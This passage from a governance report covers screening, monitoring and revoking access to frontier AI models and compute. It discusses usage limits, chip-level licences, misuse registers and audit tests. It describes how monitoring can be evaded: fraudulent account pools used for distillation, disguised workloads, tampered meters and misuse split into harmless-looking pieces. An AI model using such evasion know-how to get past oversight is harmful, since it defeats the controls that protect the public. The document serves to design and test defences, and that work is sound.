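The auction produces $364,000 more value for harmless recipients than the lottery does, but it also gives permits to nine additional dangerous applicants. It is better only if dangerous recipients each do less than about $40,000 of harm on average. For access that could cause millions of dollars of damage, the lottery is much safer, even though it gives some permits to people who barely want them.

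An auction makes more sense after screening. If checks had removed all but one of the dangerous applicants, auctioning the 100 permits would give one to a dangerous applicant, the same as the lottery, and the other 99 to the harmless applicants with the most use for them. The seller would have to ban resale, or at least screen each later buyer, because an attacker who failed the checks could otherwise buy a permit from someone who passed. The seller could also reserve some permits for hospitals, universities and others whose work is worth more to the public than they can afford to bid.

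## Monitoring recipients and withdrawing access

Whatever method a gatekeeper uses to choose recipients, the facts it relied on go out of date. The logistics company might fill out its application truthfully, pass every check in January, and have new owners by March. Its only security engineer might leave, or its route-planning project might fail and its managers might sublet the unused chips.

Recipients may also become able to do more with a model even if the developer never changes it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*. A user might give the model more computing time per question, connect it to better tools, or combine it with restricted data that the developer never had. In one of their examples, a new way of using extra computing time let a small open model perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. A developer may therefore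 need to reassess a tier it judged safe months earlier, even if the model and users are the same.

### Starting with small limits

A credit card company often gives a new customer a low limit and raises it after some months of on-time payments. Over time, it relies less on the application form and more on a behavioural score, which it regularly updates using account activity such as missed payments and sudden cash withdrawals. For larger business loans, banks commonly review the borrower every year and include a change-of-control clause that may require the borrower to repay early if someone new takes over the company.

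A cloud provider could likewise rent the logistics company 100 chips for two weeks, then the other 900 if the early jobs matched the stated purpose. But good conduct is weaker evidence about attackers than about borrowers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 recipients is dangerous, 60 per cent of those misuse their access within three months, and the gatekeeper detects half of this misuse. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are invented.) The gatekeeper then catches 30 per cent of the dangerous recipients, so about 7 in 10,000 recipients with clean records are still dangerous, compared with 10 in 10,000 of all recipients at the start.

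Small initial limits are still useful because they restrict what an undetected attacker can do in those three months. But before raising a limit tenfold, the gatekeeper should ask for new evidence, such as confirmation from one of the company's clients that the project exists.

Limits on individual accounts don't work if one customer has thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. They trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy honest user could easily exceed. For limits to be effective, a gatekeeper has to link such accounts, for example by looking for shared payment details or similar patterns of requests.

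Gatekeepers should review recipients when their circumstances change, as well as on a fixed schedule. If a gatekeeper reviews each recipient once a year, a change of owner will go unnoticed for six months on average. Quarterly reviews would cut this to about six weeks but take four times as much work. It takes less work to require recipients to report a sale, a new administrator or a new purpose within a few days. Dishonest recipients won't comply, but the gatekeeper can then withdraw their access for failing to report, without having to prove misuse.

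### What each gatekeeper can see

| Gatekeeper | What it can observe after approval | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | Reports from exporters and recipients, results of inspections | Everyday use |
| Chip seller | Repair requests and, on suitable chips, location | Who uses the chips and for what |
| Cloud provider | Bills, number and type of chips, power use, network traffic, login locations | The customer's code and data |
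| Model developer | Requests and answers on its own service, payments, login locations | What users do with the answers |

Some of this evidence is much easier to fake than the rest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) notes that customers can falsify much of their personal information, including their apparent internet address. They can hardly alter the billing records, because the provider counts the chips and hours. Power use and traffic between chips fall in between, because customers can disguise them by changing how their programs run, but this would probably slow the work down.

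*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits in which providers would use billing records to report their largest customers' total computation twice a year. The estimated total depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, and a provider that cannot measure utilisation has to assume a figure. The earlier assumption of 40 per cent gave about 3 × 10^24 operations for the logistics company's rental, while 60 per cent would give about 4.7 × 10^24. Such an estimate can distinguish a small project from a huge one, but not settle a dispute about a customer just over a threshold.

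Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips working at a steady rate and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. If the logistics company had said it would run many small route-planning jobs, three weeks of this pattern would be a good reason to ask questions.

Software can help recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but doubt that these would be as accurate in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even with 95 per cent accuracy, a provider that classified 10,000 jobs a month would get 500 wrong. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

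A developer that runs its own service can compare a user's requests with their application for access. If a hospital's security team spends months repairing its own servers and then starts asking about a power company's control systems, the developer should find out why. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud company serving models could combine two weak signals, a warning about dangerous content and an unusual rise in computing use. It would then open only the relevant logs, unless the activity fitted a verified user's known work. That exception would spare many honest users from review, but an attacker who had taken over a hospital's account could also use it to avoid review.

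A chip seller sees least after delivery, although newer chips may be able to confirm their location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300,000 km per second × 0.004 seconds ÷ 2 = 600 km away.

A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy or the owner may be delaying the signal. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, and report that Nvidia is developing such a system. Such systems cannot locate chips still in a crate. They also suggest that officials could pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Neither method shows who is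 renting the chips.

### What stays hidden

A cloud provider cannot read its customers' code, so it may know that the logistics company trained a large model for three weeks but not whether the model plans deliveries or writes malware. This also makes enforcement imprecise. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider can easily shut off an account but cannot currently single out one model within it. If the logistics company had sublet its chips to 20 firms, suspending its account because of one of them would cut off all 20.

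Confidential computing could reveal a little more. It runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's owner cannot read, and the hardware can issue a signed statement identifying the program. A customer might use this to prove that it stayed below a computing limit or ran a particular safety test, without showing anyone its model. However, companies developed the technology to protect customers' secrets, so by itself it reduces what the provider can see. It helps with monitoring only if the customer agrees to run software that reports the relevant facts. Even then, the signed statement would not show what the customer plans to do with the finished model.

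Ansari thinks this use of confidential computing still needs research. The versions for AI chips that Ansari reviewed could not protect a job spread over several chips, but training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around Intel's SGX, an older system for ordinary processors.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons to keep their work private. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes an experiment in which researchers led by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and other traceable secrets. Between July and November 2026, intruders obtained data from at least three providers and tried to use some of the secrets. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, and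 some providers appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings. Any gatekeeper that stores more of its customers' work gives thieves more to steal, though these results don't show that the leading developers leak prompts.

Trade secrets are a further problem, because a customer may be renting chips from a competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop models and rent out computing power. Detailed usage data can also reveal something about the customer's data, even if the provider never opens a file. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about governments, which could abuse detailed knowledge of chip use for surveillance or to obstruct legitimate work.

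Goemans and colleagues suggest inspecting only logs that an automated filter has linked to a specific kind of misuse, such as developing a pathogen. A gatekeeper could also require two employees to approve each inspection, record who read what, and delete the logs after a fixed period. But a filter that flags almost no honest customers will also miss attackers who break a dangerous task into innocent-looking pieces. Goemans and colleagues also question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially workable.

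It seems reasonable for the amount of inspection to depend on the kind of access. A provider needs only usage totals for most large compute rentals, but a developer that removes a model's cyber safeguards for someone should be able to read what that person asks the model to do. A researcher who objects to this monitoring can keep using the standard model.

### Sharing records

Someone who loses access at one gatekeeper can apply to another, which may not know about the earlier misuse. Lenders deal with a similar problem through credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders and share them with other lenders.

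Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli analysed the practice in a 1993 paper, *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*. In their model, each bank knows which of its local customers are safe but cannot judge people who arrive from another town. Sharing records lets banks judge newcomers too, so they gain more from it when borrowers move often. But a bank that shares its records helps rivals win its best customers, which gives it a reason to refuse. Sharing should reduce defaults, but its effect on total lending is uncertain because banks lend more to safe newcomers and less to risky people who used to pass as safe.

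In a 2002 comparison of countries, Jappelli and Pagano found more bank lending and lower credit risk where lenders shared records, whether through private bureaus or public registers. These countries may also differ from others in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was caused by sharing records.

Shared records can also improve conduct, because borrowers know that other lenders will see a default. In a 2000 paper, Jorge Padilla and Pagano showed that sharing only defaults can have a stronger effect than sharing everything, because a default does less harm to a borrower if the rest of the file shows lenders a good risk. A register for AI access should perhaps also record misuse and little else, which would be better for privacy too.

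Such a register would help less than a credit bureau does. If five of the 20 dangerous applicants in the earlier example had already lost access elsewhere, the register could identify at most those five, and only if they applied under the same identities. It would probably work best against people who repeatedly resell access or open fraudulent accounts.

AI developers already share some warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* confirms that they have done so, and says they may share information about potential attackers. Meserole (2026), the forum's director, told Congress that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2026, Hindustan Times'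 *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed taking part, but Anthropic and Google declined to comment.

Unlike a credit bureau, the forum does not appear to run a common register of customers that an applicant could inspect and correct. Cloud companies seem to share even less about who rents their chips. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing a platform for sharing this information, modelled on how US banks share information about suspected fraud. It would help to catch customers that divide their work among providers.

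A register for AI access might contain the following entries.

| Entry | Who reports it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed serious misuse | The gatekeeper that investigated | Five years |
| Resale or sharing of access | The gatekeeper that investigated | One year |
| Suspension during an investigation | The gatekeeper that suspended access | 30 days, unless the investigation confirms misuse |

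Gatekeepers should not report refusals to the register, because most people who fail a check are harmless. Gatekeepers should also keep prompts and project plans out of it. An independent operator could run the register and answer only questions about a named applicant, so that no company could browse its rivals' customers.

Some reports will be wrong. A Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013 found that about one in five American consumers had an error in a credit report that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it. The operator should therefore tell people when a gatekeeper reports them, unless this would damage an investigation, and let them see and challenge the entry. If the gatekeeper cannot support its report within 30 days, the operator should delete it and notify everyone who received it. A match should lead to questions rather than automatic refusal, since the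 applicant may only share a name with the offender.

Rivals that agree to refuse the same customer may be organising a boycott that is illegal under competition law, so each gatekeeper should make its own decision, and the register should contain nothing about prices. The European Court of Justice said in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a Spanish credit register, that such systems do not generally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot tell which rival supplied a record, and all lenders can join on equal terms. Developers of frontier models would struggle to meet the first condition. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and legal protections for sharing information. A law could provide these and give applicants a right to correct mistakes.

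European privacy law would require the register to have a legal basis, accurate entries and limits on how long entries are kept. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. An operator that supplied specific, checkable facts would therefore face less legal risk than one that gave every applicant a secret risk score.

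### Licences built into chips

To give gatekeepers some control over chips after a sale, researchers have proposed offline licensing, in which a chip needs a digital permit to keep running at full speed. This permit is separate from the legal export licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe the main parts of the system, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The chip's owner asks the licence issuer for permission to do more computing. The issuer can review the owner at this point.
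2. The issuer creates a licence that names the chip, allows a set amount of computation and carries a number. It signs the licence with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature, using a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot alter. It rejects licences meant for other chips and licences with old numbers, which prevents copying and reuse.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles.
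5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

Suppose the logistics company owned 1,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, each performing 10^15 operations a second and busy 40 per cent of the time. A licence for 10^21 operations would last each chip

10^21 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A thief who stole the chips could use them for at most a month at that rate. Daily licences would reduce this to a day, but the issuer would have to produce 1,000 a day for this company alone, and a technical fault at the issuer could stop honest customers' work.

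Parts of the system already exist. Intel has sold licences that unlock features on some of its processors, and Nvidia's H100 has counters that record how much work it does. But Ansari points out that Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and that software can reach them, so they would be weak protection against an owner who wanted to cheat. Ansari says secure metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. The firmware update that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed would be quicker but easier to tamper with, so it might deter a careless company but probably not a government.

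An owner with physical possession of the chip might tamper with the meter or with the part that slows the chip down. Anyone who stole the issuer's secret key could create valid licences for any chip. Older chips without the necessary hardware would keep working as before. The meter also measures only the amount of computation, so a month's licence granted for route planning would also allow malware development.

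The political objection may be harder to overcome. The licence issuer could disable another country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences, and Ansari expects many governments to find this unacceptable. Several countries could control renewals jointly, but then any dispute among them might delay a renewal.

### From a question to revocation

When monitoring reveals something odd, a gatekeeper needs options between ignoring it and closing the account.

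| Response | When to use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Use no longer matches the stated purpose | Access continues while the recipient explains |
| Reduced tier | The explanation is incomplete, or the company has a new owner | The gatekeeper lowers limits or restores safeguards |
| Suspension | Serious misuse is possible, or someone may have stolen the account | All access stops while the gatekeeper investigates |
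| Revocation | The investigation confirms serious misuse, or the recipient won't cooperate | The gatekeeper closes the account and any linked ones |
| Report to authorities | The law requires it, or other people are in danger | Police or the export authority receive the evidence |

The gatekeeper can report a recipient to the authorities before revoking access. It should also avoid questioning the recipient if doing so would warn an attacker who could finish the attack within minutes.

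The earlier rule for approving applicants shows how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose that stopping a dangerous recipient now would prevent $5 million of harm, while a two-day suspension would cost a harmless one $20,000. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the recipient is dangerous exceeds

$20,000 ÷ ($20,000 + $5,000,000) ≈ 0.4 per cent.

If permanent revocation would cost a harmless recipient $2 million in lost work, the same calculation gives 29 per cent. A gatekeeper can therefore suspend access on fairly weak evidence, provided it investigates quickly and reverses its mistakes. For a hospital fighting off an attack, two days without the model could cost far more than $20,000, so moving it to a reduced tier would usually be better than suspending its access. Anyone who loses access permanently should be able to appeal.

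Developers report some cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse described in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Stricter controls on those models may be part of the reason, but the report covers only selected cases, and the models were available for only part of the period.

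Revoking access stops future use but cannot undo what a recipient has already done. A customer that has downloaded a model's weights can run them elsewhere. A customer that has finished training its own model can take that model elsewhere, although the provider might freeze any copy still on its servers if the contract or a court allowed it. Closing the 24,000 fraudulent accounts could not remove what the Chinese companies' models had learned from Claude's answers. If a recipient has already obtained working attack code, the most useful response is to warn whoever can fix the flaw it exploits.

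Gatekeepers should therefore repeat their strictest checks just before any step they cannot reverse. A cloud provider, for example, could check who owns the logistics company on the day the company asks to download its finished model, even if it passed the same check three months earlier.

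## Testing whether the checks work

After a year of screening, neither the number of applicants a developer refused nor the number of incidents its recipients caused shows whether the checks work.

The earlier example had 100,000 applicants, 20 of them dangerous, and the check flagged 2,018 people. (These figures, and those in every worked example about AI access below, are invented.) If the developer refused everyone flagged, it would keep out 18 dangerous applicants. If it instead refused 2,018 applicants at random, it would report the same number of refusals but keep out only 0.4 dangerous applicants on average.

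A year without known incidents is only slightly better evidence. Suppose each dangerous recipient has a 2 per cent chance of causing an incident that the developer hears about that year. The real check lets through two dangerous people, so the chance of no known incidents is 0.98², or 96 per cent. Selecting recipients at random lets through nearly 20, and the chance is still about 67 per cent.

To learn more, the gatekeeper has to go looking for its own mistakes.

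| Measure | How to find it | How a gatekeeper could flatter itself |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | Send in mock applicants who ought to fail | Make them crude and easy to spot |
| False refusals | Have someone else review a sample of refusals | Show the second reviewer the first decision |
| Delay | Time every case from application to decision | Stop the clock while the applicant answers questions |
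| Cost | Count staff hours on both sides | Leave out the applicants' hours |
| Displacement | See whether refused applicants get the same thing elsewhere | Look at only one supplier |

A gatekeeper should publish all five measures together, because it can improve any one of them by making the others worse. For instance, refusing every applicant would eliminate false approvals and most of the delay.

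### Posing as customers

The largest tests of this kind come from the trade in shell companies, which exist on paper but do no business of their own. International rules require the firms that set them up to identify the real owner. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do in *Global Shell Games*, sending 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required.

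The researchers assigned the customer profiles at random, so differences in the replies must come from the profile or chance. One consultant was low-risk and lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that is a warning sign of terrorist financing under international guidelines. A fourth was also low-risk but offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

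Of the firms' replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID. This includes the 22 per cent that asked for no identification; the rest of this group asked for weaker identification. The other 52 per cent were split almost evenly between firms that wanted certified ID and firms that refused the business. The results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms, are shown below as shares of all emails sent.

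| Profile | Emails | No ID required | Certified ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption signs | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism signs | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Signs of corruption made almost no difference to the chance of an offer without ID. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the firms may have been slightly more careful with these customers, but not much more. The firms were also less likely to demand certified ID from these customers. Signs of terrorism did reduce offers without ID, though about one email in 18 still received one.

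A failure to reply is harder to interpret, because a firm might ignore a customer it distrusts. When the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to the firms that had never answered, more than 90 per cent ignored that too, so most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. However, the riskier profiles got fewer replies than the low-risk one, and since profiles were assigned at random, some firms probably did screen by not answering.

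Telling firms about the rules had little effect. In the separate American sample, mentioning that the tax authority enforced them reduced offers without ID from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in that sample asked for certified ID. Findley and colleagues calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get an offer without ID. The count was about 8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. They conclude that rich countries were unwilling, rather than unable, to enforce the rules.

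The researchers measured firms' email replies and never bought a company. Some firms might have asked for a passport before filing the papers, so the results cover offers rather than completed sales.

In 2020–21 the team repeated the experiment with a larger pool of firms. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that offers without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails, while requests for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. They call the comparison tentative because the pool had changed, but it shows no clear improvement. Governments had meanwhile introduced public registers of beneficial owners, often without checking the entries. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

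In the same paper, the strictness of a country's laws in 2010 accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between countries in how firms behaved in the first experiment. Reading a gatekeeper's written policy is therefore a poor substitute for testing how the gatekeeper behaves. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes using shell companies with different levels of risk to ask for accounts at internationally connected banks around the world. According to the 2022 paper, the banks also showed remarkably little sensitivity to the customer's risk.

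### Ordering fragments of a pandemic virus

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and many check both the requested sequence and the customer. To test those checks, researchers at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies. Esvelt (2024), a member of the team, testified to the Senate that the FBI had approved the test. The customer used a pseudonym, had published nothing in molecular biology, and gave the address of a non-profit organisation with no laboratory.

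Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that 36 companies shipped them influenza fragments. The researchers had disguised the orders, though less thoroughly than they could have. Only one company asked for proof of authorisation, and it did so because it had spotted the toxin ricin, which the researchers had also ordered in pieces. It sent the influenza fragments without comment.

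The experiment showed that a stranger with no plausible reason for wanting the fragments could obtain them from almost every company asked. It did not show that any buyer could start a pandemic. The fragments were legal to buy and individually harmless. The team did not make the virus, and practised joining fragments using only harmless equivalents. Turning the right DNA into an infectious virus is a further, harder step. The 1918 strain is also unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because related modern strains have left people with some immunity.

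The test could not show whether a company had missed the sequence or had recognised it and shipped anyway. Several companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily, told the researchers that they had recognised it. They shipped because the fragments were legal, and said they could not see what a customer was ordering elsewhere. Several added that they would lose customers to less careful companies if they demanded authorisation.

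This is a fair reply to the charge of incompetence, but it is also an admission that the voluntary system did not keep the material from an unsuitable customer. According to the American Council on Science and Health, 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped the material, as did 24 of the 25 other companies. The researchers disguised the two groups' orders differently, so the rates are not strictly comparable. As of 2022, a company had to demonstrate its screening to join the consortium but was not retested afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

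The team retested eight American companies outside the consortium by ordering undisguised influenza fragments some weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the companies. All eight shipped the fragments without verifying the customer's identity or asking for authorisation.

The newest evidence suggests that legal requirements work better than persuasion at getting companies to screen. Edison and colleagues report that after France publicised its rules on some DNA fragments in 2024, more of the companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier declined free ones. The paper gives no figures, and its co-author Esvelt co-founded SecureDNA, which offers one of the free tools, so an independent count would be useful. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined gene-synthesis executives in asking Congress to make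 screening mandatory, according to Quartz (2026).

The next step would be to test the customer checks separately from the sequence checks. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan to send companies test sequences and made-up customer profiles through their normal ordering systems. A team could send the same sequence under a suspicious profile and a reassuring one to see whether the profile affected the company's response.

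### What refusal figures prove

Edison and colleagues want researchers to register before they can buy such fragments, under a lighter version of the US select agent programme. That programme licenses work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Institutions must register and show that their facilities are secure, and the FBI checks each person who will have access for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction.

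Background checks on American gun buyers disqualify people on similar grounds and cover far more people. From 1994 to 2015 officials processed almost 200 million applications for gun purchases or permits and refused about 3 million, or 1.5 per cent, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Each refusal means that a check found a disqualifying record, or what looked like one. The figures do not show how many of the people refused would have hurt anyone, how many of them bought a gun privately instead, or how many others never applied because they expected to fail.

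The statistics also do not show false approvals. In 2017 a man killed more than two dozen people at a Texas church with a rifle he had bought after passing a background check. The Air Force had convicted him of assaulting his family but had not sent the record to the FBI. The statistics had counted his purchase as an ordinary approval.

Some dangerous people have no record for a check to find. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. He kept his access to anthrax until 2007. A low refusal rate among scientists could mean that nearly all of them are safe, or that the disqualifying criteria miss the dangerous ones.

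### A test for AI access

A developer or cloud provider could have an outside team run a similar test on its own checks. The head of the company would agree to the test in writing, and the police or export authority would know about it, but the staff reviewing applications would not. The team would register real companies lawfully and apply through the ordinary form. Signing in a false name would have been a crime, so the shell-company researchers avoided it. A test that includes identity checks therefore needs volunteers who use their own documents, or cover identities issued by the government. If the provider approved an application, it would open an empty account or cancel the order before shipping.

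The team should create applications in pairs that differ in one randomly assigned feature. For example, half the mock logistics companies could explain where their money came from and half could not. If the gatekeeper approved both halves equally often, the answers about funding would not be affecting its decisions.

The number of mock applications needed depends on the false-approval rate the gatekeeper wants to rule out. If none of 300 independent applications were approved, the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate would be about 1 per cent, as with the earlier clean record among 300 recipients. Each approval would increase the number of applications needed to rule out the same rate.

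| Mock applicants approved | Trials needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The team must choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the bounds no longer hold.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the team sends 300 applications but uses only 30 made-up companies, ten times each. If the results for each company have a correlation of 0.5, the test is worth only

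300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent trials,

and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Spreading the applications over a year and varying the companies would help, and would make it harder for reviewers to recognise the pattern.

A large developer could afford three hundred trials, but they would still be a substantial burden. The shell-company researchers estimated that each reply took a firm three to five minutes, whereas a mock AI applicant could trigger a ten-hour investigation costing $600. If every applicant did, the test would cost the gatekeeper $180,000 and occupy the earlier team of reviewers, who can finish 30 cases a week, for ten weeks. Genuine applicants would wait longer unless the gatekeeper hired extra staff for the test.

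### Finding false refusals and displaced customers

Blind second reviews can estimate how often the gatekeeper wrongly refuses applicants. The gatekeeper would mix 200 refused files with 200 approved ones, remove the original decisions, and give the files to experienced reviewers who have time to make phone calls. If the reviewers would have approved 60 of the 200 refused applicants, an estimated 30 per cent of refusals are false, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. For a gatekeeper that refuses 2,000 people a year, that means roughly 470 to 730 would have been approved on a second look.

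A disagreement does not prove that the first reviewer was wrong, since nobody knows for certain which applicants were harmless. The outside team can therefore include mock applicants for whom the right answer is known in advance. These applicants should pass but look unusual, such as a real charity's security team with no audited accounts.

Another method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 60 points, applicants who scored 59 and 61 are probably much alike, so later differences between them mostly result from the decision. Suppose the gatekeeper surveys 400 applicants on each side three months later and finds that 35 per cent of those it refused have obtained similar access from another supplier, compared with 10 per cent of those it approved. The refusals therefore caused about 25 per cent of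 the refused applicants to go elsewhere.

This comparison fails if reviewers add a point or two for applicants they like. A suspicious pile-up of scores at 60 and 61 would be a sign of that. It also applies only to applicants near the cut-off, and reveals little about attackers. Even if the danger there were ten times the pool's average of 1 in 5,000, the 800 applicants would include only one or two dangerous people. (Random approval, discussed earlier, reaches applicants further below the cut-off but puts others at risk.)

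Displacement also affects how to publish the results. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80 per cent of DNA companies must screen to reduce risk meaningfully, and argues that less than full coverage can work if attackers don't know which companies screen. Publishing a ranking of gatekeepers would show attackers where screening is weak. Edison and colleagues gave companies more than 90 days' private notice before publishing. Testers of AI gatekeepers could give similar notice, send named results to a regulator, publish only the overall rates at first, and later name any gatekeepers that fail a retest.

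### What mock applicants miss

A bound of 1 per cent applies only to the kinds of applicant that the testers imitated. Suppose nine in ten dangerous applicants are ordinary criminals, whom the gatekeeper approves 1 per cent of the time, and the tenth works for a foreign intelligence service and gets through 80 per cent of the time. The overall false-approval rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9 per cent.

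If the testers had imitated only the criminals, they would have missed nearly all of the problem, including the applicants who could do the most damage.

Testers posing as applicants have difficulty imitating a state. A foreign intelligence service can run a genuine company for five years before it applies, or recruit someone who already works at an approved hospital. Testers on a one-year contract don't have that long, and they cannot lawfully bribe a reviewer or steal a researcher's identity. Their tests also reveal nothing about a recipient who applies honestly and changes his mind later.

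Each mock applicant in the basic test applies only once, but skilled attackers learn from refusals. A gatekeeper should therefore also hire a few expert teams, give each one perhaps $100,000 and six months, and let them adapt after every failure. The test should measure how much time and money a team needs to get in, and record which route it used. If every team fails, getting in probably takes more money and time than they had, which should deter an extortionist who expects to make $50,000 but not a government.

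## Where checks on recipients fail

Real failures show what gatekeepers have missed, which tests with mock applicants can only predict. The public record of these failures is uneven because gatekeepers describe the frauds they caught, prosecutors describe the cases they expect to win, and nobody reports the frauds that are still undetected. Even so, the known cases involve quite different mistakes, and fixing one kind often does little to prevent another.

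### False identities

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies could not have passed an honest check. Anthropic says they used proxy services, businesses that resell access through fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned with a new one. It also mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. A reviewer who looked at a single account could easily have found both the customer and the request plausible.

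Anthropic then tightened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. It also built software to recognise accounts that were working together, but the copying continued. According to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, the company told two senators in a June letter that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At least 122 million of those must either have come after 5 June or have been missed in the letter's count. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

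The September figures may be larger partly because Anthropic had become better at finding the accounts. Outsiders also cannot easily check how Anthropic identified the companies, which are its competitors. But Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other US security agencies made a similar accusation that month against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

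Besides asking new customers for better documents, providers can limit how much each new account uses. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If each new account could make only 100 exchanges a day, the same traffic would need 30,000 accounts. If each false identity cost $20, a figure invented for illustration, the total cost would rise from $70,000 to $600,000. Honest customers who needed more could pass a stricter check to get a higher limit. Usage limits and software that links accounts are forms of monitoring rather than screening, but they make the identity check more valuable because a fraudster has to beat it many more times.

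Anthropic says it saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It offered both only to selected organisations, so outsiders could not use false documents to apply for access.

A genuine track record can also mislead. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting software flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker had a real record of reported flaws, which was suggested earlier as evidence that is hard to fake. A five-year record of such work is still much harder to acquire than two payments.

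### Hidden end users

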